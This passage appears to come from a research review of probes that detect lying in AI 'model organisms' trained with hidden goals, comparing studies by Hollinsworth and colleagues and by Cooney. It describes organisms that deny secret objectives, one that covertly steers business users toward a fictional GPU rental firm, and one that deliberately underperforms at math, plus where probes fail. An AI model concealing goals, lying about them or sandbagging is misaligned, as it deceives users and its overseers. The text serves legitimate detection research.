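Asking the model about itself doesn't avoid the problem. Without any special training, Llama 3.3 70B wrongly confessed to four hidden traits on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models. It also claimed to have a hidden objective. Many earlier model organisms were built on Llama 3.3 70B, so a confession from one of them is weak evidence of what it believes.

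### The same denial as a lie and as the truth

Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results from probes on seven of the same organisms. Their training set, FIBS, contains 163,016 conversations, half with a falsehood and half without. Most of the falsehoods contradict something earlier in the conversation, so the researchers could label them without knowing anything about a particular model. About three quarters of the conversations include an added question such as "Did you answer accurately?", followed by a reply that may or may not be honest.

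Their most flexible probe, the axial probe, is a small neural network that combines activations from six layers and from every token of the last question and answer. At test time, the researchers usually add a question about whether the reply was truthful, run the probe once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and use the difference between the two scores. This cancels anything about the conversation that raises or lowers both scores equally.

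In one test, two model organisms denied having the same hidden goal. One had the goal and was lying, while the other didn't and was telling the truth. The researchers removed the reasoning, leaving transcripts with the same structure. The axial probe separated the two sets with an AUROC of 99.5%. It caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. No one could have separated them by reading the text, and neither could a probe that detected only whether a claim was true in general or widely believed.

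Success varied across organisms. For each one, Hollinsworth and colleagues compared denials of its own goal with honest denials of other organisms' goals. The AUROC was above 90% for five of the eight organisms, between 81% and 83% for the two with a secret about gender, and 63% for the one that underperforms at math. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the median share of lies caught was only 40%.

A much simpler method did equally well on average. The researchers asked the organism whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". This method had a median AUROC of 91.3%, against 90.8% for the probe. The signal therefore also affects the answer the model is about to give, and is not hidden deep in the activations.

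### Why the two sets of results differ

For a closer comparison with Cooney's probe, Hollinsworth and colleagues left the reasoning in place, dropped the added question and used honest answers to control questions as the negative examples. They also tested simple linear probes that they had trained on FIBS, each using the activations from one layer.

| Probe | Secret agendas, such as inventing citations | Secret about the user's gender | Underperforming at math | Median AUROC |
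|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Did you lie?" | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Linear, one of the four deeper layers | 0.72 to 0.80 | 0.81 to 0.92 | 0.60 to 0.79 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Axial | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

The more flexible probe accounts for about half of the improvement in the median if we go by the best single layer, and for all of it if we go by the worst. The larger training set may explain some of the rest, but so may other differences between the studies. Cooney's figures average over organisms built on two Qwen models, while Hollinsworth and colleagues used only the newer one. The two groups also wrote different questions and read the activations at different points. To test the effect of the training data fairly, researchers would need to train the same probe on each set and change nothing else.

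The results conflict less than they seem to. The 0.65 for Cooney's probe is a balanced accuracy at a fixed threshold, while the 99.5% is an AUROC for one favorable pair of organisms. On the same measure, the typical figures are 0.75 and about 0.9.

### What else could separate the denials

The two organisms that give the same denial have different weights, so their activations could differ for reasons unrelated to belief. For example, one was trained to answer questions about the hidden goal's topic, and a probe might detect that special training rather than belief.

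An organism called bird-labs is a good control. Its system prompt states whether the user is a paying business or on a free plan. With businesses, it steers questions about graphics processors toward renting from a fictional company, and it denies doing so. With free users, it behaves normally. The weights and the topic are the same, and only one line of the prompt differs. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to businesses but flagged 2% of the denials to free users. Special training on the topic can't explain most of that difference. It may explain a little, because the denials to free users still scored higher than honest answers about other goals, with an AUROC of 75%.

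But the line about the user changes more than the belief. Bird-labs was trained to imitate a model whose prompt described the secret goal and ordered it to deny the goal convincingly, but only for business users. The business setting may therefore also activate a learned habit of concealment. A probe that detected concealment would produce the same scores as one that detected a conflict between what the model says and what it believes. Probes trained on FIBS might well detect concealment, since some FIBS conversations come from models instructed to lie.

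Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested the organism that underperforms at math. When they put an example of it answering a math question badly earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUROC on its denials of the hidden goal rose from 63% to 93%. They suggest that without the example, the model may not believe it has the goal. That is possible, but the example also puts evidence against the denial into the conversation, and the probe's training set is full of falsehoods of that kind. If a probe's failure can count as evidence that the model lacked the belief, its successes are weaker evidence that it detects beliefs.

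Their other tests of belief have similar gaps. In one, a model gives the same answer to an exam question ten times out of ten, then receives a hint pointing to another option. It answers again and has to say whether it would have given that answer without the hint. The probes did very well on most models, but the new answer matches the hint exactly when the model has switched, so a probe could succeed by comparing the two. In another test, models developed in China answer politically sensitive questions, and a judge model decides which answers are false. All the probes reached at least 98% on every model except the smallest. However, the researchers assumed that the models had learned the true account in pretraining and didn't confirm this for each question.

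Another model organism could help show whether a probe detects belief or concealment. Researchers could train a model to deny a goal as firmly as bird-labs does, under the same kind of order to keep the goal secret, but never give it the goal. Its denials would be true, but it would have the same habit of concealment. A probe for belief should rate the denials as honest, while a probe for concealment should flag them.
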